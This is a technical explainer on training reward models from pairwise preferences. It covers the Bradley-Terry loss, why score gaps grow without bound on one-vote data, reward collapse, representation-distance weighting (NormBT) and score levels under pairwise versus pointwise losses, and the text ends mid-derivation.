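# How training on pairwise preferences shapes the calibration and scale of learned scores

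## How comparisons become scores

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score, which should be higher for better responses. Developers of language models mostly train reward models on comparisons, in which a person or another language model reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Because these annotators don't assign scores, the scores get some of their properties from training alone, such as a typical difference between good and bad responses and an average that may be higher for one prompt than for another. The standard training method converts the difference between two scores into a probability that the higher-scored response would be picked. Researchers disagree about how far to trust that probability and how much its accuracy matters.

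Reward models are important because of their role in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model, now called the "policy", so that its responses score higher.

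In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out how to rate chess players from tournament results by giving each a "playing strength". According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), little followed for about a quarter of a century, and the model is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered it independently in 1952. Neural networks were brought to the problem through work on web search. *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (Burges, Shaked and colleagues, 2005) proposed a probabilistic cost function for ranking and used it to train a network called RankNet. Microsoft Research's retrospective, *RankNet*, describes it as the first of three generations of ranking algorithms that the company shipped. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to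 reinforcement learning. Contractors watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games and picked the better clip, and a network trained on those choices supplied the reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Reward models for language models are trained the same way, using written responses instead of clips.

### What a preference dataset holds

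A record in a preference dataset consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the winner, which most datasets store by marking one response "chosen" and the other "rejected". Christiano and colleagues dropped pairs that a rater could not compare, but they let raters call two clips equally good, in which case each clip got half the vote. A fraction like this is a soft label. The usual label is a hard label, which records one winner from one vote.

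Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that each response is typically compared only once, with one other response, so N responses yield only N/2 comparisons. They contrast this with a public leaderboard that compares language models, where 130 models have received more than 1.7 million votes, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. That is enough data to estimate a separate rating for each model. One comparison per response is too little to rate each response separately, so a single network scores them all, and what it learns from one pair carries over to responses with similar features.

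The network is usually a language model with a small layer added. As it reads the prompt and the response, it computes a long vector of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). In the common design, which Lambert describes, the vector at the last token, called the representation, goes through a linear layer that multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results. The sum is the score, and it has no upper or lower bound. Training uses only the difference between scores, so any constant the layer adds cancels out.

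### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

The Bradley-Terry model gives every item a positive strength. If two items have strengths a and b, then

P(first beats second) = a / (a + b)

so an item three times as strong as its opponent wins three times out of four. To get from strengths to scores, write a = exp(s) and b = exp(t), where s and t may be any real numbers, and divide top and bottom by exp(s):

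P(first beats second) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − t))) = σ(s − t)

Here σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half. P depends only on the gap between the scores, s − t. Solving for the gap gives s − t = log(P / (1 − P)), so under this model the gap is the log-odds of winning.

If two responses have scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the gap is 1, and the model gives the first a 1/(1 + exp(−1)) = 73% chance of winning, or odds of about 2.72 to 1. If a third response scores −0.8, its gap to the first is 2, so the model gives the first an 88% chance of beating it, even if nobody ever compared the two. The same figure comes from multiplying the odds along the chain, since 2.72 times 2.72 is about 7.4, and odds of 7.4 to 1 are 88%. Hamilton and colleagues recount a 1955 argument by Good that derives the Bradley-Terry model from this multiplication rule.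 The rule also limits which preferences the model can represent. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) discusses this limitation.

The training loss follows from maximum likelihood, the principle of choosing the parameters under which the recorded data would have been most probable. Let s now be the score of the chosen response and t that of the rejected one. The probability of the recorded vote is σ(s − t). Treating votes as independent, one multiplies these probabilities over all pairs; taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns a quantity to maximize into one to minimize. Divided by the number of pairs, the result is the Bradley-Terry loss:

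loss = average over pairs of −log σ(s − t)

In the example, a vote for the response that scored 1.2 gives a loss of −log 0.73, or 0.31. A vote for the other response makes the gap −1 and the loss 1.31. A network that gave every response the same score would have a loss of log 2, or 0.69, on every pair.

Now suppose a hundred people voted on that pair and 73 picked the first response. The average loss over their votes is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share who picked that response, which puts the gap at log(73/27), or 0.99. With enough votes per pair, minimizing the loss therefore recovers the log-odds. But with a single vote, the share is 100% and the log-odds are infinite, so the gap can keep growing.

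### What the votes leave open

Adding 5 to both scores in the example gives 6.2 and 5.2, which leaves the gap at 1 and the loss unchanged. Because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt without changing any comparison. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, write the altered score as r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where x is the prompt, y the response and c any function of the prompt alone. The loss therefore does not determine the average score for a prompt, or its level, so a response that scores 6.2 on one prompt may be no better than one that scores 1.2 on another.

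Chess ratings have a milder version of the same freedom. Statisticians remove it by convention, and Fang and colleagues list the common choices as making all the scores sum to zero or setting one reference player at zero. Fixing one constant is enough if some chain of games connects every player to every other. Preference data have no such chain between prompts. The comparisons for each prompt form a separate group, linked to the others only by the network's shared weights. According to the appendix of *ResponseRank* (2025), scores are comparable only between items, or features of items, that similar training comparisons connect. Christiano and colleagues normalized their learned rewards to zero mean and a constant standard deviation before training on them, partly because the data leave the position of the rewards undetermined.

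Doubling all the scores changes the predictions, from 73% to 88% in the example, so the votes constrain the scale of the scores. But the formula contains a constant that is easy to overlook because its value is 1. The general form is σ(gap / T), where T is a "temperature" that sets how large a gap must be to produce a given preference rate. If 73% of people prefer a response, a gap of 1 with T = 1 fits their votes exactly as well as a gap of 2 with T = 2, so the votes determine only the ratio of the gap to T. Elo ratings in chess use the same curve in other units, and a gap of 1 on the reward model's scale corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

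Sun and colleagues show where the constant comes from. They suppose that each response has a fixed true utility, that every annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the annotator picks the response with the larger total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal), the result is the Bradley-Terry formula with T = 1. If the biases spread more widely, T is larger, but a harmless change of units can absorb it into the utilities. It is a stronger assumption that the spread is the same for every prompt and every pair, since this rules out questions on which annotators are more erratic. On such a question, votes would split more evenly and the fitted utility gap would shrink, even if the responses differed in quality as much as elsewhere.

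The curve that converts a score gap into a probability is also a choice. Assuming normally distributed biases gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model, though Hamilton and colleagues report that it usually fits data about as well as the Bradley–Terry model. Christiano and colleagues changed the curve more noticeably by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Their predicted probability therefore never exceeds 95%, however wide the gap, and a gap of 1 corresponds to 71% instead of the 73% it would be without that assumption.

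### Right order and right confidence

The usual test of a reward model is accuracy, the share of labeled pairs in which the chosen response has the higher score. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the score gap, while calibration also depends on its size. The sigmoid converts the gap into a probability that the higher-scoring response wins. This probability is the model's confidence, and it is never below 50%. A reward model has pairwise calibration if, at every level of confidence, the higher-scoring response wins that share of the time. For example, it should win 70% of the pairs in which the model's confidence is 70%.

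Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from the observed share of wins. Pairs are sorted into bins by confidence, and ECE is the average absolute difference between each bin's mean confidence and its observed share of wins, weighted by the number of pairs in the bin. Log loss, which needs no bins, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, averaged over pairs. On training pairs, this is the same as the Bradley-Terry loss. When log loss is used as a test, it is computed on held-out pairs.

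In the invented example below, two models score the same ten pairs of responses. Both rank all the responses identically, but every gap between model B's scores is twice the corresponding gap between model A's.

| Pair | Favored response won? | A: confidence | A: log loss | B: confidence | B: log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 60% | 0.51 | 69% | 0.37 |
| 2 | yes | 60% | 0.51 | 69% | 0.37 |
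| 3 | yes | 60% | 0.51 | 69% | 0.37 |
| 4 | no | 60% | 0.92 | 69% | 1.18 |
| 5 | no | 60% | 0.92 | 69% | 1.18 |
| 6 | yes | 80% | 0.22 | 94% | 0.06 |
| 7 | yes | 80% | 0.22 | 94% | 0.06 |
| 8 | yes | 80% | 0.22 | 94% | 0.06 |
| 9 | yes | 80% | 0.22 | 94% | 0.06 |
| 10 | no | 80% | 1.61 | 94% | 2.83 |
| Average | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0.59 | 82% | 0.65 |

Both models have an accuracy of 70%. The favored response won three of the first five pairs (60%) and four of the last five (80%). Model A's confidences match both figures, so its ECE is zero. Model B's are off by 9 points in one bin and 14 in the other, for an ECE of about 12 points. Its log loss is also worse, mostly because it gave 94% to the loser in pair 10. If its gaps were three times model A's, its log loss would be 0.80, worse than the 0.69 of a model that gives both responses 50% in every pair, but its accuracy would still be 70%. Halving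 model B's gaps turns its confidences into model A's and doesn't change any rankings.

A low ECE does not show that a model can tell easy pairs from hard ones. A model that gave all ten favored responses a flat 70% would also have an ECE of zero, because seven of them won. Its log loss would be worse, however, at 0.61 against 0.59 for model A. Bins this small would also be useless in practice, since one changed vote moves the observed share by 20 points. Both ECE and log loss depend only on the gaps between scores, so neither measures the level of the scores.

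### What the scores are for

The simplest use of scores is best-of-n sampling, which generates several responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order within the prompt matters, so models A and B would make the same choices. Filtering is more demanding. A developer scores a large pool of responses to many prompts and keeps, say, the top 30% as training data, so the free constant for each prompt affects which responses are kept. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this kind of filtering on responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Before selecting, they subtracted from each score the average score of other, separately generated responses to the same prompt. This didn't change any ranking within a prompt, but the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six of their main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The levels of those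 models' scores evidently contained some information about quality, whatever its origin. Fixed cutoffs have a similar problem. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) argues that purely relative scores make it hard to set a threshold above which a response is good enough.

Reward models were developed in RLHF to train a policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Best-of-n needs only the ranking of the scores, but this algorithm uses their values, so the size of the gaps between scores can matter, depending on how the algorithm normalizes rewards. Training also pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. Over-optimization occurs when scores keep rising while true quality stalls or falls.

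## What the gradient does to the gaps between scores

Training forms the gaps between scores through many small corrections. At each step, the training program computes the Bradley-Terry loss on a batch of labeled pairs and the loss's gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each model parameter. It then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. The effect on a gap is easiest to follow for free scores, where each response has its own score that can change without affecting the others. A reward model's scores aren't free, because one network produces them all, but much of their behavior also appears in the free case.

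### The push on a single pair

With s again the score of the chosen response and t that of the rejected one, let d be the gap s − t. The loss on the pair, −log σ(d), has two slopes:

slope with respect to s = −σ(−d)

slope with respect to t = +σ(−d)

Gradient descent multiplies each slope by a small step size and subtracts the result from the corresponding score. The chosen response's score therefore rises by the step size times σ(−d), and the rejected response's score falls by the same amount. The factor σ(−d), the push, equals 1 − σ(d), which is the model's probability that the rejected response would be preferred.

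| Gap before the step | Probability given to the chosen response | Push on each score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 0.95 | 3.05 |
| −1 | 27% | 0.73 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The gradient on each score is at most 1 in size, and it is 1/2 when the two scores are equal, so even a badly misranked pair moves its scores at most twice as far as a pair with equal scores. As the preferred item's score rises above the other's, the gradient shrinks but never reaches zero. Beyond a gap of about 3, each further unit divides it by roughly 2.7. The two scores move by equal amounts in opposite directions, so their average stays the same if they are adjusted directly, but it can drift if a network produces them.

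### Where the push stops, and where it doesn't

Suppose now that several people vote on the same pair and a share p of them pick response A over response B. Let d be A's score minus B's. Each vote for A pushes A's score up by σ(−d), and each vote for B pushes it down by σ(d). Averaged over the votes, the push on A is

p × σ(−d) − (1 − p) × σ(d) = p − σ(d)

The push on the gap is the share of votes for A minus the predicted share. It raises the gap when the prediction is too low and lowers it when the prediction is too high, so the gap moves toward the log-odds of p, the actual share who prefer A, where the loss is lowest. If 75% of people prefer A, the gap settles at 1.10. If it overshoots to 2, the push becomes 0.75 − 0.88 = −0.13 and the gap narrows again. A soft label of 0.75 has the same effect as the votes it represents.

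With one hard label, p is 1 and the push stays positive at every finite gap. To see how fast the gap grows, let both free scores start level, and let τ be training time, the step size multiplied by the number of steps. If the steps are small enough to treat τ as continuous, the chosen score rises and the rejected score falls at the rate σ(−d), and so

rate of change of d = 2σ(−d) = 2 / (1 + exp(d))

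Multiplying both sides by 1 + exp(d) and integrating from a gap of zero gives

exp(d) + d = 2τ + 1

Once the gap d is a few units wide, the exponential is much larger than the other term on the left, and d is close to log(2τ). The gap reaches 1 at τ = 1.4, 2 at τ = 4.2, 3 at τ = 11, 5 at τ = 76, and 10 only at about τ = 11,000. When the gap is large, doubling the length of training adds only about log 2, or 0.69, to it.

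By contrast, the gap for a pair with 75% support is within 0.03 of 1.10 by τ = 10 and has almost stopped changing. The hard-labeled pair's gap is 2.9 at that point, which corresponds to 95% confidence based on one person's vote, and nothing in the data indicates that training should stop there. The final gap for a hard-labeled pair depends as much on the step size and number of steps as on the annotator's label.

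### Ford's condition

In 1957, L. R. Ford Jr. found the exact condition under which the Bradley-Terry model has finite estimates. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, state it in terms of teams and games. All the estimates are finite if and only if the teams cannot be divided into two groups such that one group won every game between them.

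If such a division exists, adding the same positive constant to the score of every team in A leaves the gaps within each group unchanged and makes every result between the groups more probable. Adding the constant again improves the fit further, so no finite set of scores fits best. If the groups never played each other, the data don't determine the difference between their scores, just as they don't determine the difference between scores for different prompts.

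Yan (2014) gives the condition for finite estimates in terms of a graph with an arrow from each winner to the team it beat. There must be a path along the arrows from every team to every other. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the condition holds, and the best estimate gives all three teams equal scores. A single upset can keep the gap between two teams finite. If one team beats another 99 times and loses once, the gap is log 99, or about 4.6, but if it wins all 100 games, the gap is infinite.

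Preference data with one vote per pair fail Ford's condition as badly as any data could. If each response appears in only one comparison, as is typical, the responses can be divided into a chosen group and a rejected group, so that every comparison is between the two groups and the chosen group wins them all. Butler and Whelan call this complete separation, meaning that some set of scores orders every recorded comparison correctly and the fitted probability of every recorded outcome is 1. Collecting more pairs of this kind doesn't help, and collecting more votes on the same pairs helps only if some of the voters disagree.

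Butler and Whelan describe an iterative fitting procedure that runs until it hits its iteration limit, which usually happens because some of the estimates don't exist. One remedy is to add a term to the loss that penalizes large scores. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) proves that a bell-shaped prior centered on zero, which amounts to such a penalty, always yields a unique and finite set of scores.

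### Separable data and shared weights

A network scores every response with the same weights. In the simplest case, a developer freezes the representations and trains only the linear layer. The gap for a pair is then w·z, where w is the layer's weights and z is the chosen response's representation minus the rejected one's. The loss becomes −log σ(w·z), which is the loss of logistic regression, the standard linear method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome.

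The gaps grow without limit if the data are separable, meaning that some w makes w·z positive for every pair. Doubling such a w doubles every gap and lowers the loss. If no such w exists, every w puts some pairs in the wrong order. The gradient from those pairs grows as w grows, so training settles at a finite w.

Suppose a reward model has one weight, applied to one feature, which is whether a response is the longer of the two. Among 100 training pairs, each with one hard label, the longer response won 60. The weight settles where the predicted probability that the longer response wins is 60%, which is a score gap of 0.41. The gap stops growing there, even though each pair has only one label, because all the pairs share the weight and the 40 in which the shorter response won pull it down. If the model is given enough features to identify each pair, it can fit those 40 exceptions too. The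 data become separable, and the gaps start to grow again.

Limited capacity can therefore have the same effect on one-vote data as repeated votes have on a single pair. The size of this effect in a real reward model is harder to know. A representation commonly has a few thousand entries, and a preference dataset may have tens of thousands of pairs, so a linear layer on frozen representations may well be unable to order every pair correctly. But developers usually train the whole network, which can reshape the representations until the layer can order every pair correctly.

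Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2018) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when logistic regression is trained on separable data without regularization, the length of w grows forever but its direction converges to the maximum-margin direction. This direction makes the smallest gap in the dataset as large as possible for a given length of w. In the limit, the pairs that are hardest to separate all have gaps of about the same size. This is true whether the public would split 51 to 49 or 99 to 1 on such a pair, since each has one recorded winner. How much wider the other gaps are depends on where the representations lie.

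Convergence to this direction is extremely slow, logarithmic in the rate at which the loss converges. The free pair's loss falls roughly as 1/(2τ), so cutting it tenfold takes ten times as much training and widens the gap by only log 10, or 2.3. Soudry and colleagues use their result to explain why continuing to train can help after a model classifies every training example correctly, even while its validation loss is rising. In a reward model, the order of the scores would still be improving while their size was getting worse, because the direction of w determines which response in a pair scores higher and the length of w determines how large the log loss is on each mistake. The theorem covers linear predictors and, in a restricted setting, one layer of weights in a deep network. It does not cover a fully trained reward model, though the argument about doubling w applies to any network that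 ends in a linear layer.

The logarithmic growth also depends on a fixed step size. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019) studies how the step size and the shape of the loss at large gaps affect the speed. If the program enlarges its steps to compensate for the shrinking gradient, a free gap can grow in proportion to the number of steps rather than to its logarithm. Adam, the most common type of optimizer for language models, partly compensates automatically, because it divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's recent size. Gaps may therefore widen further in a few thousand steps of real training than the slow growth of the free pair suggests.

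Real training runs end long before any of these limits, and a run that makes a single pass over the data may avoid the problem almost entirely. On a single pass, every pair is new, so its label is a random draw from annotators' possible votes. The push then averages out to p − σ(d), where p is the share of annotators who would pick a given response. The stopping point is again the log-odds of p, as far as the network's features allow the model to reach it. Later passes reuse the same vote instead of drawing a new one, so p becomes 1 for the recorded choice in every pair that the network can recognize.

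Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) remark in *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* that applying the sigmoid to individual scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model often gives values close to 0 or 1. This suggests that scores in practice are often several units away from zero. It isn't direct evidence of wide gaps between scores, since the sigmoid maps both 6.0 and 6.5 to values near 1, although they differ by only 0.5.

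### Ranked lists and reward collapse

Some developers ask annotators to rank several responses to a prompt and then train on every pair in the ranking. Suppose four responses start with equal scores. Each of the six pairs pushes the winner's score up by 0.5 and the loser's down by 0.5. The top response wins three comparisons, for a total push of +1.5. The second wins two and loses one, for +0.5, and the remaining two get −0.5 and −1.5. The top and bottom responses move most only because they win or lose most often, and after one step the four scores are evenly spaced.

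These numbers don't depend on the prompt or on how good the responses are. Suppose one prompt asks for a short story, and its four responses range evenly from excellent to dull. Another asks for the capital of a country, and two of its four responses are right and two are wrong. An annotator who must give a strict ranking will still put the two right answers in some order, perhaps by style. The training program then receives the same information about both prompts, a ranking from one to four. Ideally the scores would be evenly spaced for the stories and fall into two clusters for the capital.

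Song, Cai and colleagues (2023) showed in *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* that they end up identical instead. Their analysis keeps all scores between 0 and 1 and replaces the log-sigmoid with a general increasing function U, the utility of a gap. For each prompt, training maximizes

sum of U(higher-ranked score − lower-ranked score) over all pairs in the ranking

If the network is flexible enough to give every training response its optimal score, it can solve this problem separately for each prompt. But the formula doesn't include the prompt, so every prompt with the same number of ranked responses has the same optimal set of scores, a result known as reward collapse.

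The shape of that common set depends on U. When U(x) = x, the sum for four responses with scores r₁ to r₄, from best to worst, is

3r₁ + r₂ − r₃ − 3r₄

which is largest when r₁ and r₂ are both 1 and r₃ and r₄ are both 0. Longer lists split the same way, with the upper half of the ranking at one bound and the lower half at the other. Utilities that flatten out as the gap grows reward the model less for stretching gaps that are already wide, and they leave more scores in the middle. The table gives the distribution of scores that different utilities approach as the list gets longer. Several entries are Beta distributions, a family on the interval from 0 to 1 with two shape parameters. When both parameters are 1 the distribution is uniform, and as they fall towards zero more of it piles up at the ends.

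| Utility of a gap x | Limiting distribution of the scores | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| x | half at 0, half at 1 | two spikes |
| x to the power a, with a between 0 and 1 | Beta with both parameters (1 − a)/2 | heavily piled up at both ends |
| log x | Beta with both parameters 1/2 | moderately piled up: about 20% of scores lie in the lowest tenth of the range |
| −1/x | uniform | evenly spread |

The ordinary log-sigmoid can behave like more than one of these, depending on the allowed range of scores. For small gaps it is almost a straight line with slope 1/2, which is why the starting pushes, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, are exactly half the coefficients in the sum above. The best scores for four responses can be calculated directly. If the range is 1.10 (log 3) or less, the two upper responses sit at the top of the range and the two lower ones at the bottom. The best scores are 3, 2.18, 0.82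 and 0 with a range of 3, and 10, 6.68, 3.32 and 0 with a range of 10, which is close to even spacing.

Common reward models put no bound on the score, so they are the limiting case of an ever wider range. A strict ranking fails Ford's condition because the arrows only run down the list, so unbounded scores keep moving apart without limit. By the result on maximum margins, their proportions approach those that make the smallest gap as large as possible for a given overall size of the scores. The smallest gap is always between neighbors, so this makes the gaps between neighbors equal, and the scores approach the proportions 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. (Under gradient flow from equal starting scores, the middle gap stays smaller than the outer two by a constant 0.29, which matters less as all three grow.) This is also a collapse, but to equal spacing instead of two clusters. The stories get roughly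 the right scores by luck, and the two correct answers about the capital end up as far apart as a correct answer and an incorrect one.

To test the theory, Song and colleagues built a dataset in which they defined the true reward as the length of the response. They cut answers to different lengths to get eight responses per prompt. For one type of prompt the lengths were spread almost evenly, and for the other they clustered around two values. A sentence in each prompt indicated its type. Reward models trained with any one fixed utility gave both types of prompt much the same distribution of scores. Their remedy, a "prompt-aware" utility, uses x for prompts whose answers should form two clusters and −1/x for prompts whose answers should spread out. This largely restored the difference, but rankings don't contain the information needed to choose the utility, so someone has to know in advance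 how the quality of the responses to each prompt is distributed. The experiment also favors collapse because its rankings are long and noise-free. If several annotators ranked the same responses and sometimes disagreed, the gaps between scores could settle at finite log-odds, which could differ from prompt to prompt.

An ordinary reward model trained on pairs doesn't necessarily come close to this limit. *InfAlign* (2024) examined one trained on Anthropic's helpfulness preferences. For each of ten test prompts, it scored 100 responses and plotted each score against its rank among the 100. Under complete collapse, the ten curves would coincide. For most prompts, the points fell well away from the diagonal line on which score and rank match, and the distance varied between prompts. The plot doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns scores on training data and these responses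 weren't in the training data. But it suggests that shared features can preserve differences between prompts that free scores would lose.

### Representation distance

When each score is a free parameter, two pairs with the same gap produce the same gradient on their scores, but when a network computes the scores, those pairs may change its weights by very different amounts. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) traces this difference to the distance between the representations of the two responses in each pair.

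They measure an update by the norm of the gradient, its length as a vector, and split this into a part for the linear layer and a part for the backbone, which is everything below that layer. For the linear layer the result is exact:

gradient norm, linear layer = σ(−d) × ‖z‖

Here ‖z‖ is the representation distance, the length of the difference between the two representations. For the backbone there is only an upper bound:

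gradient norm, backbone ≤ σ(−d) × ‖w‖ × L × ‖z‖

The constant L comes from an assumption of smoothness, that responses with similar representations also respond similarly to small changes in the backbone's weights. Combining the two parts gives

gradient norm, whole network ≤ σ(−d) × k × ‖z‖, where k = √(1 + (L‖w‖)²)

The factor σ(−d), the push from the beginning of the section, depends on how wrong the model is, while the distance does not. If the assumption holds, the bound guarantees that a pair with nearly identical representations produces a small update, however badly the model misranks it. It doesn't guarantee that a distant pair produces a large update, because the backbone's gradient could lie far below its bound. Xie and colleagues treat the gradient norm as proportional to the distance. The inequality alone doesn't justify this, but they also checked it by measurement. Among pairs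 with almost the same gap, the gradient norm rose steadily with the distance.

The distance between two responses' representations affects their gap more strongly than it affects the weights. One step on the linear layer adds the step size times σ(−d) × z to w. Since the gap is w·z, the pair's own gap grows by the step size times σ(−d) × ‖z‖². If two pairs have the same gap but one is twice as far apart in representation, its gap grows four times as much. (Training the backbone adds further changes that this calculation leaves out.) A wide gap may therefore mean that people strongly preferred one response, or just that the network represented the two responses very differently from the start.

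Xie and colleagues illustrate the problem with two pairs. In one, the chosen response refuses a harmful request and the rejected response complies, so the texts have little in common. In the other, the responses are nearly identical computer programs, one of which contains a logical error. Annotators' preferences are clear in both cases, but the programs have similar representations and produce a much weaker update. The same pattern appears in RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models score the better of two responses higher. Of its four categories, Reasoning has the shortest average distance between responses and the smallest average gradient.

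Whether weak updates on close pairs are a defect depends on why the pairs are close. If the two responses differ by one decisive mistake, as Xie and colleagues expect in carefully curated data, weak updates waste the most useful examples. But the responses may also be about equally good, in which case the label is nearly random and a weak update does little harm. Research on active learning, which studies how to choose examples to label, has even prioritized distant pairs, on the grounds that the model learns more from each label. When Xie and colleagues weighted the loss by such a criterion, accuracy rose by about a point on RewardBench's Safety category but fell by 2.5 points on Reasoning.

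Their own method, NormBT, goes the other way. It multiplies each pair's loss by

m / (‖z‖ + ε)

where m is a running average of the distance over recent batches and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A pair at half the average distance counts about double, and a pair at twice the average distance counts about half. The program treats the weight as a fixed number when it computes the gradient, so the network gains nothing by moving representations around to change it. The running average keeps the typical weight near 1 even if all distances grow during training.

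NormBT changes which gaps grow first, but it doesn't stop them from growing. For a free pair, a weight of 2 has the same effect as doubling the training time, which in the long run adds 0.69 to the gap. NormBT also removes only part of the effect of distance. In the linear layer, it cancels one of the two factors of ‖z‖, so a gap grows at a rate proportional to the distance instead of its square.

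Xie and colleagues tested the method by training Google's small open model gemma-2b-it as a reward model on 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of public preference datasets. The figures are accuracies on RewardBench, in percent:

| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 72.25 | 95.25 | 40.35 | 77.97 | 75.41 |
| NormBT | 73.57 | 95.81 | 39.80 | 77.97 | 80.71 |

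Nearly all of the improvement in the average comes from Reasoning, the category with the shortest distances. Label smoothing, which restrains gaps by softening every label, lowered the Reasoning score to 72.28. With Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a different dataset of 80,000 pairs, NormBT raised Reasoning from 67.05 to 74.60 and the average from 80.31 to 81.48, though Chat fell by 2.2 points and Safety by 1.1. Among the pairs that only one of the two gemma models ordered correctly, NormBT's advantage was clearest where the representations were close together, as the gradient analysis predicts.

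These results concern only the order of the scores, as does a further test with best-of-n sampling, in which a larger reward model rated the responses picked by the NormBT models higher. Neither test shows whether the gaps became better estimates of the log-odds. The gain in average accuracy is also small compared with the differences between laboratories. Zhou and colleagues trained the same gemma model on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback with another group's method and reached an average of 73.0 on RewardBench, where that group had reported 69.5. Comparisons within one laboratory avoid most of that variation, and NormBT beat the ordinary loss in all four combinations of model and dataset that Xie and colleagues tried.

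## What happens to the average level of the scores

The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't depend on the average level of a prompt's scores, but that level still shifts during training. The shift mostly affects people who compare scores across prompts when the scores come from an ordinary reward model, but it can ruin a language model's output in methods that compute scores from that model's own probabilities.

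### A total gradient of zero

The slopes of the loss on a pair's two scores, −σ(−d) and +σ(−d), add up to zero. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, extend this to a prompt x with any number of responses and pairs. They add up the slopes for all the prompt's scores and call the sum the total score gradient, G(x). If every score for the prompt rises by a small amount ε, then

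change in loss = ε × G(x)

so G(x) measures how much a change of level alone would raise or lower the loss. When a loss depends only on gaps, each pair adds a slope to one response's total and subtracts the same slope from another's. G(x) is then zero for every prompt, whatever the scores are.

Pointwise losses have separate terms for the chosen and rejected responses. One example, from a method called aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), is

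loss = −log σ(s) − log σ(−t)

where s is the chosen score and t the rejected one. Its total gradient is σ(s) + σ(t) − 1, which is zero only when s = −t. Take a pair with scores of 6.2 and 5.2. The Bradley-Terry loss pushes the first up and the second down by 0.27 each. The pointwise loss pushes the first up by 0.002 and the second down by 0.99, so the level falls, and if the scores are free it keeps falling until they lie about equally far from zero on opposite sides.

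Gorbatovski and colleagues compared pointwise and pairwise training on a toy problem. Small networks received one number for the prompt and one for the quality of a response, and learned to score the better of two responses higher. For about half the prompts, the researchers added 0.9 to the quality of both responses, which changes their level but not their order. Pointwise training removed more of this difference between prompts from the scores than pairwise training did. At intermediate network sizes, pairwise training also ranked responses more accurately. Their explanation is that correcting the levels uses capacity that the network could have used to rank the hard pairs.

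The pattern was similar in language models with eight billion parameters, where four pairwise methods scored on average 5.1 percentage points higher than four pointwise ones on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which another language model judges the responses. With three billion parameters, the difference was only 0.5 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues leave open whether removing differences in level is good. But the toy problem suggests that one source of a pairwise-trained model's levels is features of the input that the loss does not train the model to cancel.

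### How shared weights move the level

A total gradient of zero keeps the level fixed only if each score can change separately. Suppose a reward model has two features, a response's length in hundreds of words and its number of factual errors. The chosen response has the features (1, 0) and the rejected response (2, 1). Both weights start at zero, so both scores are zero and the push is 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, each push changes the weights by 0.05 times the features of its response:

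| | Change in the two weights | Effect on chosen score | Effect on rejected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward push on chosen response | +0.05, 0 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| Downward push on rejected response | −0.10, −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.25 |
| Both together | −0.05, −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.15 |

The gap between the scores has widened from 0 to 0.10, but both scores have fallen, and their average level is now −0.10. Because the rejected response is longer, lowering its score reduces the weight on length by more than raising the chosen response's score increases it. The chosen response has some length too, so its score also falls. Further steps change the weights in the same proportions, so the level falls at the same rate as the gap grows, and with a single hard label neither change ever stops. If the annotator had picked the longer response, both scores would have risen.

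For any linear layer, let h_c and h_r be the representations of the chosen and rejected responses and η the step size. One step changes the scores by

chosen: η × σ(−d) × (‖h_c‖² − h_c·h_r)

rejected: η × σ(−d) × (h_c·h_r − ‖h_r‖²)

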